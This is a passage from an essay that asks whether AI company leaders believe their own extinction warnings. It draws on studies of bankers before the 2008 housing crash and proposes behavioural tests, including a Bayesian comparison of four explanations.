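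His point about regions is the weakest. The managers bought more than the analysts in 2004 and 2005, and the gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York. We would expect the opposite if the managers had been cautious where prices looked most dangerous. However, the California comparison covered only 52 people.

Griffin's point about rank is stronger, and it matters here because AI companies' leaders are not middle managers. He cites research that found bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost an average of $30 million each. But he also cites a study in which insiders at banks with more exposure to real estate sold more stock in 2006. He concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus on whether top bankers saw the crisis coming.

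Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* raises a simpler objection. John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on the crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman collapsed. A few anecdotes don't refute a comparison of 1,200 people, because managers who expected a crash should still have bought less than the analysts on average. But buying a house reveals little about the beliefs of someone so rich that the price hardly matters to him, and the heads of AI companies are closer in wealth to Paulson than to a vice president with a mortgage.

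Even if the managers didn't see the crash coming, the study can't show why. They may have deceived themselves, as Bénabou's model of groups would suggest, or made the same honest mistake about the market as many other people. In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. This hints that people who knew the market but didn't package loans were better able to see the crash coming, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

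The managers could also have known that many of the loans were bad. In a summary for the website VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong say that if Wall Street was complicit in lowering lending standards, it apparently didn't expect this to cause a wider crash. Griffin says that 11 banks confirmed in legal settlements that problems with the loans were widely known inside their companies. Both claims can be true, because a banker could know that the loans he handled were bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Likewise, emails showing that an AI company's staff knew a safety test was poor would not show what they thought about extinction.

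### Looking for the equivalent of a house

Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble* suggests a thought experiment for distinguishing bad incentives from mistaken beliefs. Suppose a banker in 2005 had known exactly how his bonuses, stock options and career would turn out. If he would have made the same decisions, his incentives were the problem. The managers' home purchases suggest he would have chosen differently.

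Unlike a banker, who could keep his old bonuses after the crash, an AI leader would keep nothing after human extinction. If she were certain that her next model would kill everyone, she would presumably cancel it, whichever of the four views is true of her. Her incentives can explain her conduct only if she thinks the model probably won't kill everyone, so we need to know how likely she thinks that outcome is.

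A leader's private finances are a poor guide to whether she believes her own warnings. A banker who expected a crash could gain by selling his house, but a leader who expects extinction can't buy anything that will pay her afterward. A 20 percent chance of extinction also gives her little reason to stop saving. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 2.2 percent a year, which should affect her saving about as much as a 2-percentage-point drop in her investment returns.

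An effect that small would be undetectable in one person but might show up in a large group. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found that people who professed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. To look for a similar pattern in AI, researchers could copy the bankers study by comparing the pension contributions of 400 people at AI companies with those of 400 equally paid engineers elsewhere.

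The results would be hard to interpret, because people who expect AI to go very well may not save either. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk said on a podcast in January not to worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots would end scarcity. Other people who expect powerful AI might save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which households receive AI labor in proportion to their wealth, which gives them a reason to get rich before powerful AI arrives.

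Economists disagree about how the expectation would affect interest rates. Some have argued that it would raise them, whether people expected AI to go well or badly. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University replies that the rate on safe investments could fall to near zero even as growth rose from 2 to 11 percent.

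AI leaders' shelters attract more attention than their savings. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The disasters he and his friends discussed included man-made viruses, AI uprisings and fights between nations over scarce resources, according to Fortune (2023). Gas masks and antibiotics might help in an epidemic, but they would be no use against a machine that could kill everyone. When an interviewer asked Altman in October 2023 whether he had a bunker because of AI, he said he had "structures", but that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong", according to Business Insider.

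In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team that they would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI, according to people who were there and spoke to the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI*. He thought the researchers would need protection because governments everywhere would want the technology (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). He seems to have taken its power seriously, but he was worried about the threat from other people, not about extinction.

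Family plans are no more informative. People have children during wars, and a woman who thinks the world has an 80 percent chance of surviving may well decide that having a child is worthwhile.

Extinction would make both shares in an AI company and the cash from selling them worthless. A leader who keeps her shares may doubt that a smaller accident will ruin the company, or she may just want to keep her voting power.

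A better equivalent of the house would be a risk that could harm the leader without killing them. An executive who says her company's AI agents are safe enough to sell could let them manage her own savings and read her medical records. If the staff who test the agents kept them off their home computers, while staff at other technology companies did not, that would be evidence of how much the testers trust today's safeguards, but it would reveal little about what they think about the risk of extinction.

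### Tests at work

If the belief guides a leader at all, it should guide her at work, where she can affect the danger.

One could ask a leader about the risk on a stage, in a private conversation and at a launch meeting, using exactly the same question each time. The wording matters. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Fortune (2026) summarizes, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI as the cause. It should not have risen, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. A leader's answer may therefore double from one interview to the next just because the question was different.

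An outside body could ask each company's leaders for a written estimate of the risk from AI every three months and keep it sealed for five years. This would encourage candor because leaders couldn't use the sealed estimates to impress current investors. If a leader's sealed estimate were much lower than the figure they gave in public that week, they would probably be exaggerating in public, though their confidence might also vary with their mood.

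Risk estimates collected before, during and after someone's time at an AI company would help to show whether the job had changed that person's views. The most useful estimate is how much the person thinks the risk would change if the company closed. Suppose employees' faith in the company rises during their first year. Financial interest could explain the rise, but so could knowledge, because staff see things that applicants don't. Employees who leave and sell their shares keep the knowledge but lose the financial interest, so if their faith then falls back, knowledge is a poor explanation for the rise. Many people leave because they have already lost faith, so the best cases would be those who left for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's new job in another city.

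A company's internal plans contain checkable predictions. Suppose its leaders have justified 20 launches by predicting when a rival would release a similar model, and 17 times the rival released its model later than predicted. If their errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of at least 17 out of 20 going that way would be about 1 in 780. They may have had a good reason to assume the worst about rivals. But they would still have been overestimating the pressure to hurry, and they should have noticed by the tenth launch.

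We could also count how often staff recheck results they like and results they don't. Suppose a company gets 20 reassuring safety results and 20 alarming ones in a year, and 2 of each kind are wrong. If the staff rerun 15 of the alarming tests and only 2 of the reassuring ones, with no clue which are wrong, they will catch on average 1.5 of the false alarms but only 0.2 of the false reassurances. Some of this imbalance could be honest, since it is reasonable to check a surprising result more closely. But a leader who fears a catastrophe should want the reassuring results rechecked more often, because a false reassurance might kill everyone, while a false alarm might delay her by a few weeks. She could have the staff decide which tests to rerun before they learn the results.

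When a company sets a threshold in advance, it creates a test of what its leaders do when the danger they described arrives. AI companies have already revised such promises, and they could have done so because they learned something or because the promises became inconvenient. It would be easier to tell which if leaders also wrote down in advance what would justify an exception. For example, a leader who continues because a rival has released an equally dangerous model is more credible if she listed that exception a year before she needed it.

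The same precaution would improve the last test, which is whether she accepts a joint halt that outsiders can verify. A leader who doesn't want to stop can always think of another way for rivals to cheat. If she has to say beforehand which inspections would satisfy her, she can't keep raising the standard as the inspectors meet it.

The table sets out what we should expect to see on each view.

| Test | Strategic talk | Reasoned choice | Compartment | Motivated estimate |
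|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in different settings | Lower figure in private | Same figure, and the question changes no plans | Same figure, but hearing the question at a launch meeting changes the plan | Same figure, with a ready defense of the plan |
| Estimates before joining and after leaving | Public figure follows the job, private one doesn't | Changes only with new evidence | Figure stays the same, but she acts on it more after leaving | Faith in the company rises on joining and falls after leaving |
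| Assumptions in internal plans | Danger appears only in papers meant for outsiders | Plans estimate what stopping would do | Danger appears in safety papers but not in schedules | Predictions err in the company's favor |
| Scrutiny of results | Depends on what outsiders will see | Reassuring results get at least as much | Even in safety reviews, but the results don't reach launch decisions | Alarming results get more |
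| A threshold set in advance | Keeps the promise if outsiders would notice a breach | Stops, or uses an exception she wrote down earlier | Stops once someone points it out | Finds fault with the threshold or the test |
| A verified joint halt | Praises the idea and resists the terms | Accepts, even if it costs her the lead | Probably accepts, since the offer reminds her of the danger | Doubts that rivals will comply, whatever the checks |

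Real people will fit more than one column. A leader might have reasoned her way to founding a company and later become biased about its rivals, and she might rarely think about extinction on launch days. The tests can still show which description fits a particular decision.

### How far one observation should move us

We can use Bayes' rule to compare the four views. We multiply each view's starting probability by the probability of the observation if that view is true, then divide each product by the sum of all four. For simplicity, we assume that exactly one view is true of a given leader and that each starts at 25 percent.

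Suppose she signs a public letter in favor of slowing down. She gives up little by signing, so she might well do it whichever of the views is right. Suppose instead that she accepts a verified joint halt on terms that will make her company lose its lead. The chances in this table are only illustrations.

| View | Starting probability | Chance she signs the letter | Probability if she signs | Chance she accepts the halt | Probability if she accepts |
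|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic talk | 25% | 60% | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| Reasoned choice | 25% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 44% |
| Compartment | 25% | 70% | 26% | 60% | 33% |
| Motivated estimate | 25% | 60% | 22% | 30% | 17% |

For the strategic-talk view, the calculation for the halt is

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.025 / 0.45 = 0.06.

The letter is weak evidence that a leader believes her own warnings, because she would be nearly as likely to sign it if she didn't. The halt is much stronger evidence, because a leader who didn't believe them would seldom accept it. Most of what we can observe about AI leaders is weak evidence for the same reason as the letter. They give interviews, sign statements and approve securities filings knowing that the public will see them, and they have reasons to do so on all four views.

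Ten letters are not strong evidence either. The first favors reasoned choice over strategic talk by 80 to 60, or 4 to 3, but later ones add very little, because a leader who has signed one letter for the sake of her reputation will probably sign the next for the same reason. Ten letters would favor reasoned choice by about 18 to 1 only if they were independent.

People who start with different opinions should also change them by different amounts. Suppose a cynic gives the strategic-talk view a 70 percent chance and each of the others 10 percent. The letter would lower his estimate for strategic talk only to 67 percent, and he could fairly say it had taught him almost nothing. The halt would lower it to 29 percent, and he would then think reasoned choice slightly more likely than strategic talk.

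A leader with no fear of AI might welcome a halt that froze every company in place while hers was ahead, because it would keep her in front. If we raise her chance of accepting from 10 to 60 percent, the probability of the strategic-talk view ends up at 26 percent, almost exactly where it began. The same signature would be better evidence from the head of a company in third place, because that person would be giving up the chance to catch up.

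Even on costly terms, the halt does little to separate reasoned choice, at 44 percent, from the compartment view, at 33 percent. We need another observation to tell them apart. Suppose that at the next launch meeting, before the halt begins, a colleague asks how much the model adds to the risk, and the leader admits that she hadn't thought about it and postpones the launch. Say the chance of this is 60 percent on the compartment view, 10 percent on the reasoned-choice and motivated-estimate views, and 5 percent on the strategic-talk view. If the two observations are independent under each view, the compartment view rises from 33 to 76 percent and reasoned choice falls from 44 to 17 percent.

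The public would not normally hear about that meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who might hear about it if they really get the kind of access employees have and the companies let them report on how leaders make decisions as well as on how the models behave.
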